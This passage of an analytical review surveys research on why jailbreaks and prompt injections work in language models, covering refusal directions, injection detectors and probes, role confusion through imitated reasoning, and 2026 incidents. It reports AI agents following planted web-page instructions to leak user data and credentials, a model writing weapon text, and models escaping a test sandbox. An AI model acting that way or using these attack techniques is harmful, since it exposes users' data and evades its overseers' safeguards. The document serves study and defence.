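| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

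Average scores on general ability tests hardly changed. On XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, Llama's refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5% and Qwen's from 9.1% to 2.6%.

Some of this improvement comes from training the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, which HARC does in addition to linking the directions. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the average success rate to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, achieving more than three quarters of HARC's improvement on each model. But it also raised unnecessary refusals on XSTest to 23.9% and 33.9%. HARC avoided this, perhaps partly because it separately penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

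The small improvement on code obfuscation supports the theory better than the average improvement does. HARC strengthens signals that are already present, and code obfuscation prompts barely activated either direction. After training, persona and rewriting prompts moved towards plain harmful requests in the internal measurements, while code obfuscation prompts stayed close to harmless ones. We would expect this if the model can refuse only the harm it detects.

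HARC also worked on larger versions of both models. On Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced the success rate of code obfuscation from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three attacks each succeeded less than 1% of the time. But someone who can retrain the model can undo HARC by training it on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against injections or against attackers who design prompts to get around it.

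In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly removed the refusal direction during training, so the model had to learn to refuse without always relying on it. This cut attack success rates by about 95% across four families of open models and six attacks. A model may therefore depend on one direction for most of its refusals after standard training, but different training can reduce that dependence.

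### Separate features for harm and refusal

A single direction may combine several smaller patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then turn individual features up or down.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for features that affected refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B across seven categories of harmful request. Some features, which the researchers called refusal features, mattered in every category, and suppressing these was particularly effective at stopping refusals. They called the category-specific ones harm features.

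Yeo and colleagues then tested whether harm features drive refusal features. When they suppressed the harm features, activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This supports the idea that the model first detects a particular kind of harm and then activates a more general refusal mechanism.

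Yeo and colleagues then examined jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. They had another model rewrite each prompt to make the harm explicit again, but Gemma refused only 38% of these plain versions and Llama only 42%. They analysed only the refused ones, so their baseline was in effect a plain request.

The table shows how far activity fell in the disguised prompts compared with the plain versions:

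| | Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | Gemma, jailbreak failed | Llama, jailbreak succeeded | Llama, jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks reduced refusal activity about four times as much as failed ones did. They barely affected the harm features in Llama but also reduced them substantially in Gemma.

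The Llama results are hard to reconcile with HARC. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that reword a harmful request to look acceptable. Chua and colleagues found that rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal and left refusal active, while Yeo and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The studies used different attacks and measurements, so both results may be right. "Semantic rewriting" could also be too broad a category to have one internal explanation.

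*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also gives evidence of suppression in Llama-3.1-8B. All 25 features selected for defending the model became less active under jailbreaks, and only six were active in any of the jailbreak prompts used for training. The paper cautions that explaining behaviour by interpreting individual features is still difficult.

The choice of features also weakens Yeo and colleagues' study. They began with features that resembled the refusal direction, so their results aren't independent of Arditi and colleagues' method, and they could have missed other mechanisms. They also used autoencoders trained on versions of the models without chat training, although their checks suggested that the autoencoders still worked.

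### The same jailbreak in a different role

A model's role can change how well a jailbreak works. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three automated jailbreaks on seven open models. They prepared each attack against a model with its default settings. Then they kept the attack text fixed and added a system prompt that gave the model one of five personality traits, such as agreeableness or openness. None of these system prompts concerned safety.

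One jailbreak succeeded 2% of the time against Llama 2 7B by default, but 58% of the time when the system prompt made the model conscientious. Another succeeded 54% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B by default, but as little as 2% with a personality prompt. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the jailbreak's success rate above the default.

Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded with any of the personalities. Testing only plain requests would therefore not have revealed these differences. Testers also need to run the jailbreak with the finished product's system prompt.

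No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. Conscientiousness raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points, but it raised another's by only 4 points and did not raise the third's. Ordinary job roles also changed the success rate. In a test where the jailbreak succeeded 14% of the time by default, asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 points, and asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

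The exact wording also mattered. In the same test, the original agreeableness prompt reduced the success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten rewordings of it averaged 18.4%. A developer who tried only the original might have concluded that an agreeable assistant was safer.

To see whether internal activity could explain these differences, Park and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using Llama 2 13B's activity just before it answered. Across the default setting and the five personalities, the average probe score had a 0.94 correlation with the attack success rate.

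That figure is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only six settings, and the researchers had trained the probe to recognise successes in those same settings. When they applied it to a new set of roles, the correlation fell to 0.61. The probe still had some predictive value, but Park and colleagues don't claim that the pattern it found causes jailbreaks to succeed.

### How far do these findings generalise?

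Directions and projections are linear measurements, and they may not fully capture refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many related directions can control refusal and that nonlinear effects matter when separating mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also challenges the single-direction account. Models may also have backup refusal mechanisms. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing active refusal features revealed dormant ones.

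Arditi and colleagues' results can still be right if refusal has several parts, because removing one direction can stop most refusals even if other directions contribute. But other parts of the refusal mechanism may still be active when the reading along that direction is low, and the model may not refuse even when the reading is high, as the semantic rewriting results show.

Observing a model's internal activity without changing it also can't establish what causes a jailbreak. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that jailbreak and benign prompts produce distinguishable activity in several open models, but they explicitly decline to conclude that the layers where the difference is clearest cause the jailbreak. Jailbreak and benign prompts can also differ in length, tone and topic, and a classifier could use any of these to tell them apart.

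One experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety mechanisms removed. Skipping the layers most associated with jailbreaks blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. This may be a useful defence, but it is weak evidence about how safety training fails, because the model no longer had working safety training to bypass. Skipping layers might have blocked the attempts simply by disrupting the model's answers.

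Most of these experiments used open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A few used models with up to about 70 billion, but none examined the internals of leading commercial models. Those models are much more capable, and many reason at length before answering, which gives them more opportunities to detect harm.

Two small models trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each of 75 small models the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The two copies were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate initial training runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed.

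Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of comparisons when only the safety training was repeated, but in 27% when the initial training run was different. They measured behaviour, not internal directions, so we don't know how much the mechanisms varied. But most studies of those mechanisms examine a single released copy of each model, so some of their findings may be specific to that copy.

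## How can one injection redirect a model and also get past its refusals?

A customer's email that gets an assistant to put weapon-making instructions into a summary causes two failures. The assistant obeys someone with no authority over the task, and it does something it would have refused even if the manager had asked. An attacker might cause both by combining an ordinary injection with a jailbreak. But the failures might also share a cause, and researchers have looked for one by studying what happens inside a model as it reads injected text.

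### Attention to the injected text

A language model builds each new token from the tokens before it, and components called *attention heads* control how much each earlier token contributes. If a planted instruction is taking over, some heads should give less weight to the user's instruction and more to the document that contains the plant. Attention Tracker, a detector that Hung and colleagues published in 2025, measures this shift. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give its score for a single head as

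$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)},$$

where $A(I)$ is the attention that the last token pays to the instruction and $A(D)$ is the attention it pays to the data. With invented numbers, a head that gives 30% of its attention to the instruction and 10% to an email scores 0.75. If an injection in the email reverses those shares, the score drops to 0.25. The detector averages the scores of the heads that reacted most clearly in training and flags inputs with a low average.

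A model can attend to an instruction without following it. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore predict an injection's presence and its success separately. They calculate almost the same ratio for every head and pass the ratios to two *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to read a property off a model's internal activity:

- The *existence probe* learns from clean and attacked inputs and predicts whether an input contains an injection.
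- The *breach probe* learns only from attacked inputs and predicts whether the model will follow the injected instruction.

BASIS blocks an input only if both probes give a high score.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attacked input above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the existence probe reached 1.000 on all six models. But many of the injections it detected were harmless in practice. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to classify a text's sentiment under one of the weaker sets of developer instructions, and it resisted 322 of 500 injections without any defence. A system that blocks every injection it detects would reject all 322 of those inputs, including the legitimate work in them. BASIS rejected 12.4% of them, and it missed successful attacks in 1.6% of the 500. Under the two strongest sets of instructions, no injection succeeded,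 and BASIS rejected at most 0.2% of the inputs.

The probes also relied on different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about 10 heads per task and the breach probe typically used 100 to 300, and the two probes' weights were nearly at right angles. Qin and colleagues conclude that sensing an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal events. The angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the breach probe was trained without clean inputs, so its training didn't favor heads that separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The 322 injections that the model resisted are stronger evidence.

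A breach here means the model followed the injected instruction, whatever that instruction was. The breach probe therefore predicts redirection, but it can't show whether the model would have refused the same request from its user.

### Injections that a model detects and obeys anyway

Other researchers look at the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, working through AgentDojo tasks. Each probe used the model's state just before a reply to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. When the attacks, system prompts and applications were all absent from the probes' training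 data, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979.

Two of the models gave similar results, 0.964 and 0.945, before their developers trained them as assistants, so the signal doesn't depend on safety training or training in the instruction hierarchy.

Having the signal didn't stop the models from obeying, which Dong and colleagues call a knowledge–action gap. They examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B's probe had correctly flagged an injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that in 47.0% of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning didn't mention the risk.

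Dong and colleagues then inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe fired. The attack success rate dropped from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A warning on every turn worked about as well, so the drop came from the warning rather than the probe. Using the probe did interfere less with ordinary work. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of clean tasks when the warning appeared only after the probe fired, compared with 54.3% when it appeared on every turn.

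This resembles the jailbreaks in which a model's internal activity still marks a request as harmful but the model doesn't refuse. In both cases, the model contains the relevant information, but that information doesn't control its behavior.

### What are the detectors reading?

Some of these signals are less reliable than you would expect from their scores. In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee retested Attention Tracker on five models. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on a set of short, single-turn injections, which matches the original claims, but 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to random guessing. The method doesn't fail everywhere, since it scored 0.72 and 0.89 on two other sets that imitate agents' work. The AgentDojo figure also comes from only 51 samples.

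Tool results in AgentDojo are long and structured, and the focus scores for clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In one small model, 41.7% of the heads gave more of their attention to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker doesn't use such heads because it detects only drops. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on all the heads. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when it was trained on AgentDojo examples, but at most 0.65 when it was trained on other data. Attention changes when an agent reads an injection, but how it changes depends on the setting.

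A probe can also score high by using cues unrelated to the injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a detector that uses none of the model's internal state, only four numbers describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. On the standard AgentDojo test, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for real probes. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer, so a probe can do well by learning how far along the conversation is and how much text the agent has read.

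To check for this, Kale and Vishwanath replaced each injection with something harmless at the same point in the same task. They then retrained the probes with two of these kinds of harmless case included, leaving out the instructions to human readers. The table shows how often the probes raised a false alarm, as the median of six models:

| Harmless case | Standard probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|
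| The same conversation with no injection | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the injection's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The standard probes follow Dong and colleagues' method, so the warning applies to their results. Dong and colleagues argued that their probes relied less on shortcuts as the training data grew, because performance on unfamiliar settings caught up with performance on familiar ones. That check can't reveal a shortcut that works in both, such as position in the conversation. Still, the standard probes used more than position, since they ranked an attack above its matching version without the injection 87% of the time. Retraining raised this to 98%.

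An earlier study by Li, Fan and Zhuang, *When AUC 0.998 is not enough*, raised the same concern. According to *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), it found that near-perfect scores can come from nuisance correlations. Kale and Vishwanath report that, in the web agent the study examined, a baseline that used only such surface data scored a perfect 1.000.

### Judging the speaker by style

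In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that models obey injections because they judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its role label. They use the term *role confusion* for cases where text gains a trusted role's authority by imitating that role.

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist an injected command. With *role perception*, the model recognises that the command came from a web page and therefore has no authority, however the attacker words it. With *attack memorization*, the model recognises a pattern from its training, such as a request for a file of passwords. Memorization fails when the attacker finds a new pattern. They think current models mostly memorize, because skilled people who adapt their attacks have succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks.

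A model might also reject a command because it doesn't fit the user's task, or because the model would refuse that request from anyone. Neither reason requires the model to have seen the attack before or to know who gave the command.

To measure role perception, Ye and colleagues trained *role probes*:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text that didn't read as instructions, 1,250 for each model.
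2. They placed the same text under each of five labels: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output.
3. They recorded the model's activity at each token and trained a probe to identify the label.

The words are identical under every label, so the probe can learn only how the label changes the model's activity. A probe trained on real conversations would also learn that users tend to ask questions and tools tend to return data. For a token $t$ with internal activity $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role, such as

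$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t).$$

The equivalent score for the model's own reasoning is "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

The first test applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with its correct label, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The second test relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for tool output never passed 20%.

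These results show that style and labels affect the same measurement and that style has the larger effect, but they don't quite show that the model has a belief about who is speaking. Putting a reasoning label on neutral text may make the model predict reasoning-like prose, and the probe might then respond to that kind of prose wherever it appears.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea without probes by asking models whether a passage had come from a tool. Models made mistakes when the passage sounded like another role or when its formatting imitated the start of a new message. Formatting often misled Gemini 3.6 Flash and style hardly ever did, while style misled GPT-5.4 more often than formatting did. The claim about style is therefore right for some models but too narrow for others.

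A model could reliably identify the role of any text by looking back to the latest special token that separates messages and reading the role that follows it, because these tokens can't occur inside a message. Edelman and colleagues suggest that models don't learn this rule because the label, formatting and style all indicate the same role in ordinary training conversations. A model that relies on any of them identifies the role correctly until an attacker makes them indicate different roles.

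### One technique in two tests

Ye and colleagues tested their theory with text that imitates the model's own reasoning. They tried it on six OpenAI models, first in a user's message and then in a web page.

The first test used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The comparison rates are for the plain requests and for standard jailbreaks, and the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's reports. In the second test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload the file. This test compared the attack with an ordinary injection containing the same command, with 100 attempts per condition.

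| Test | Comparison | With imitated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Harmful requests, two gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4% | Above 80% |
| Data theft, gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 56–70% |
| Data theft, the other models | 0–2% | 56–70% |

Ye and colleagues tested whether the attack depended on imitating the target's reasoning or only on the argument itself. They had another model reword the text so that it made the same argument in phrasing that no longer resembled the target's reasoning. Success on the harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument made little difference, as plausible reasoning succeeded 63% of the time and absurd reasoning 60%. These results are hard to explain if the model was evaluating the text as someone else's argument.

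The probe readings moved in the same direction. The imitated reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, and fell to 29% after rewording. Across 626 attempts with the original and reworded texts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

Ordinary injections gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues kept the command to steal the file fixed and wrote 212 versions of the surrounding text that varied who seemed to be speaking. They measured Userness only on the command. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

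The models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues say in their online account of the work that most leading closed models now resist imitated reasoning, apparently by treating reasoning that doesn't sound like their own as suspect. This defense protects against the known attack but still relies on style. Ye and colleagues consider the defense a safety problem in itself because it teaches models to distrust their own reasoning.

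### What each role's authority allows

Role confusion could explain how one injection causes both failures. Injected text that passes for the user's can redirect the task, but it can't get a forbidden request past the model's refusals, since the model would refuse the same request from the user. It can get past them if it passes for the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues explain that the model has nothing to resist if it treats the decision as already made. This would matter most for models trained with deliberative alignment, which work through the safety policy in their reasoning before they answer. If such a model mistakes outside text for its own finished reasoning, it may never apply the policy.

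The two tests support the idea that both attacks share a cause. The same kind of text got a chat model to give forbidden answers and an agent to leak files. In the chat test, removing the imitated style removed most of the effect. In both settings, a role score measured before the model replied predicted whether the attack would work.

But neither test shows one injection both redirecting a model and getting past its refusals. In the chat test, the imitated reasoning was in the user's own message, so no outsider was directing the model. The result was a jailbreak, because the models almost always refused the plain requests. In the agent test, an outsider directed the model, but the test compared the injection with another injection, not with a plain request from the user. Uploading a file is ordinary work for an agent with access to a computer, so this was action hijacking and may not have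 bypassed any refusal. A direct test would put the StrongREJECT requests in the web page.

Other injections redirect a model without getting past a refusal. Edelman and colleagues tested injections that imitate a user's message in style and formatting. In one set of tests, the attacker's tasks and the user's tasks came from the same pool of everyday chores, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar, which the models had no reason to refuse. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

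They also used AgentDojo's malicious tasks, some of which models refuse even from a user. For each model, they measured how often it carried out the tasks when the user asked and when the request arrived in an injection:

| Model | The user asked | The injection asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
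| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, the attacker did about as well as the user. The attacker did better only with Claude Opus 5, by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Passing for the user seems to give the attacker only the user's authority, so whatever stops the user from getting a harmful task done also stops the attacker. These totals could hide a few tasks that worked only as injections. The test also favored the attacker, because it allowed any text in the tool's output, and a real product might filter some of it.

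Some attacks don't seem to need role confusion. A model that accepts a false start time as fact isn't obeying a command. Many jailbreaks, including persuasion and code obfuscation, also don't have to imitate a trusted role. Ye and colleagues limit their claim about jailbreaks to those that impersonate a role with more authority.

### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, objected in a LessWrong post that a correlation between Userness and success doesn't prove that role confusion makes the model obey. Mogford reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b and accepted that the probes measure something real. But the style of the text could affect the probe's reading and the model's obedience separately, without one causing the other.

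Mogford tried to settle this with 16 harmful requests by changing the model's internal activity while leaving the text alone. Pushing the activity along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but not the success rate. At first this seemed to prove that the direction had no effect on whether attacks succeed. Mogford then tried a direction calculated from the difference between successful and refused attacks. This should have changed the success rate, but it barely did. The method was evidently too weak to show anything, so Mogford withdrew the claim.

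A stronger intervention, which replaced the activity for the imitated reasoning with the activity for its reworded version, reduced success from 75% to 25%. But amplifying only the part related to roles had no more effect than a random change of the same size, so this result couldn't be attributed to roles either. Mogford still doubted the theory because about 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded texts lay outside the directions the probe uses, and because CoTness no longer predicted success among texts of the same style.

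One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction measures role confusion but doesn't control it. The team had also tried steering and found that its early successes weren't robust. The causal claim rests on the experiment with the fixed command, where Userness and obedience varied together as the surrounding text changed. Obedience can't have caused Userness, because the team measured Userness before the model replied. Any third factor would have to respond to real role labels, respond to text that merely claims a role, and influence obedience. The author argued that such a factor would be role perception itself. The author conceded that the test with imitated reasoning is harder to interpret, since rewording changes many things at once.

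The reply is right that a failed attempt to steer along the probe's direction doesn't refute the theory. But the argument about a third factor leaves out the possibility that the surrounding text could raise Userness and, separately, make the command more prominent or less suspicious. Userness and obedience would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Ye and colleagues found that Userness predicted success among versions that all claimed to come from the user, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

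Edelman and colleagues add some behavioural support. When they asked two open models who had sent each part of a tool's message, the models misattributed only injections that had fooled them.

Experiments on smaller models have had more success with editing. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, calculated a direction from commands that appeared either as instructions to follow or as data to process. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could distinguish the two uses with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. They also swapped activity along this direction between prompts that called for different tools. In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% when they swapped everything except that direction.

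Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so this swap didn't change the role alone. In a separate experiment that bears more directly on injections, reducing activity along the role direction lowered attack success from 46% to 26% in a controlled test and left performance on harmless tasks unchanged. This is the best evidence so far that a direction related to roles can affect whether an attack works, although it comes from one small model. Mogford's steering might have failed because it acted at the wrong depth.

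In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in attacks on a system prompt. A probe could detect an attack from the first layer with at least 80% accuracy. But replacing the model's activity with the average from resisted attacks had little effect until late in the network, where it stopped the model from obeying the attack in 77% to 92% of cases. In their main test of indirect injections, the best success rate was 43.3%, and a random change of the same size did equally well. The finding about users who attack the developer's instructions may therefore not apply to injections in third-party web pages.

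### Three signals on the same injections

The most direct way to connect the two failures would be to measure refusal, harmfulness and role perception on the same set of injections. No known study does this.

Some studies cover harmfulness and refusal but not role perception. One is *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Chowdhury et al., 2026), which examines jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Directions for harmfulness separated the prompts more reliably than directions for refusal did, and the two kinds of direction were only weakly similar.

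Gupta and Tembey come closest for injections. They applied five methods to the same 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and compared successful and failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. PIShield is a probe for the presence of an injection, and J-Lens reads out concepts that the model could put into words. The table gives each method's AUROC:

| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
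|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks, perhaps because a model is more likely to resist an injection it clearly registers, or because failed attacks are more blatant. Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at detecting successful attacks, which fits the idea that successful injections draw the model's attention and resemble text from a more trusted role. However, the role probe measured only resemblance to system text, not to the user's messages or the model's reasoning.

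Attention Tracker did much better in Gupta and Tembey's test than in Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo test. Gupta and Tembey explicitly marked the boundary between the task and the outside content in every prompt, which may have made the shift in attention easier to measure.

None of the five methods measures harmfulness or refusal, so the results can't show which of the successful attacks got past safety training. Measuring both on matched permitted and forbidden requests would test the role-confusion account. If that account is right, a forbidden request that passes for the user's will still activate the refusal direction, and one accompanied by imitated reasoning will score high on CoTness and low on refusal. If forbidden requests succeeded while the injected text still registered as tool output, role confusion couldn't explain how they got past the refusal.

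## When a report says guardrails were bypassed, which safeguard failed?

Outsiders can't record the internal activity of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, so reports of attacks on these products have to rely on what the products did. Many reports from 2026 conclude that someone "bypassed guardrails". Writers use "guardrails" for safety training, filters, the instruction hierarchy and permission limits, and each needs a different repair.

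### Four meanings of "guardrail"

In its June 2026 report on AI browsers, the security company LayerX uses "guardrails" to mean restrictions that developers build into a model during safety training. LayerX expects a model to refuse to write a phishing campaign, hack a website or leak credentials.

The guardrail in The Register's August 2026 article *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* is an input filter. Quanta Magazine explained in December 2025 that such filters must be smaller and faster than the model they protect. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that any safety system with fewer computing resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

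An Ars Technica article from the same month, *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, describes guardrails that make up for a weak instruction hierarchy by flagging suspicious instructions and forbidding the model to carry them out. It compares them to a rail around a dangerous bend that engineers should have banked.

The safeguard that failed can also be a restriction on what the system is permitted to do. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a since-patched flaw that let outside content get around the restrictions of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and leak chats. An attacker can leak chats this way without getting the model to write anything it was trained to refuse.

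These safeguards can fail separately. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, mentions models that escaped from their sandbox during an authorised test and broke into real systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, so the relevant failure was in the sandbox.

Some exploits don't rely on the model obeying an attacker either. In August 2026 Willison called an attack on coding agents a prompt injection, though the agent had been misled by its environment. He corrected the post when a reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction.

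We can sort these reports by asking whether the model obeyed someone with no authority over the task, and whether it would have refused the same request if asked plainly. The answers are quite different for three widely reported cases from 2026.

### Grok and Gemini

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes one technique that had different effects on two chatbots, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. SecurityWeek reported both effects under one headline, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026).

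In the Grok demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a web page. Grok followed instructions planted on the page and sent an outside server the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. It didn't ask for confirmation or show a warning.

In the Gemini demonstration, the researchers typed a prompt into the public chat themselves, with no third party involved, and Gemini produced several paragraphs about building an incendiary weapon. When they modified the prompt, Gemini revealed its system instructions, including the instruction not to disclose them.

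| Effect | Did the model obey someone without authority? | Would it have refused a plain request? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok sends out the user's data | Yes, a web page | Adversa reports no test |
| Gemini writes about an incendiary weapon | No, the user asked | Probably, but Adversa gives no figures |
| Gemini reveals its system instructions | Yes, the user overrode the developer | Not because of safety training, as far as anyone has shown |

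The Grok leak is action hijacking. Chatbots that browse routinely open web addresses, and Grok might well have included the user's name in one if the user had asked. Adversa would have to make that request plainly to find out. Until someone does, there is no reason to think the leak required Grok's safety training to fail.

Adversa blames the input filter, which couldn't read the planted instructions in their disguised form, although the model could recover them. This is plausible, but Adversa doesn't report a run with the same instructions in readable form. If those had worked equally well, the filter wasn't protecting Grok and the disguise added nothing. Adversa accepts that it is an open question whether a weaker disguise would get past a particular product's filters.

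A complete failure of the filter wouldn't have leaked anything by itself. Grok also had to follow the page's instructions, and xAI's software had to let it send private data to an unfamiliar address. Adversa found no effective limit on outgoing data and no request for consent at that point, so those controls were missing rather than bypassed.

Rony Utevsky, Adversa's lead researcher, told The Register that the theft doesn't work on Gemini because its code tool can't reach outside websites. The technique could still change what Gemini wrote, but it couldn't send the user's data out through the code tool.

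The weapon text is the best candidate for a safety bypass. However, Adversa AI says in one place that the model normally refuses to write such content and in another that Gemini's safety filters normally suppress it. The technique also hid the answer from the output filter. Gemini's trained refusal may have failed, or the model may sometimes write such text, which a filter would normally catch.

Google could find out which safeguard failed by sending the model the plain request many times with the filters switched off. An outsider could at least record whether Gemini declines in its own words or the product cuts off the answer. A trained refusal seems likely for a request about incendiary weapons, but Adversa published neither a baseline nor a success rate. It also didn't report whether the instructions would have worked. The technique became much less successful against Gemini between June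 and August, and Adversa can't tell whether Google changed the filters, the model or both.

Adversa has decent evidence that the leaked system instructions are real, because repeated attempts produced the same text and it matched copies other researchers had published. But the rule against revealing them came from Google's system prompt, so a user who gets around it has performed a direct prompt injection and may not have bypassed the model's safety training.

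Neither demonstration tested whether an outsider could make a model produce forbidden content, and Ye and colleagues' two tests of imitated reasoning didn't either. Adversa says its technique works both in a user's prompt and through a web page, so one could test this combination by putting the request for weapon instructions on the page that Grok summarised.

### AI browsers that handed over credentials

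An AI browser contains an agent that can read, click and type in accounts where the user is already logged in. LayerX tested five of them (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude plugin for Chrome. In each test the user asked the agent to complete a game on a web page. All six agents copied login details from a code repository and gave them to the page.

The login details were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared. Infosecurity Magazine's June 2026 article *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* adds that none of the agents flagged the theft as a violation of their rules.

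This is action hijacking, because the agents followed instructions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The user had asked them to do what the page required, and under OpenAI's Model Spec a user can give a page's instructions some authority. But asking the agents to finish a game didn't authorise them to give a stranger access to an employer's code.

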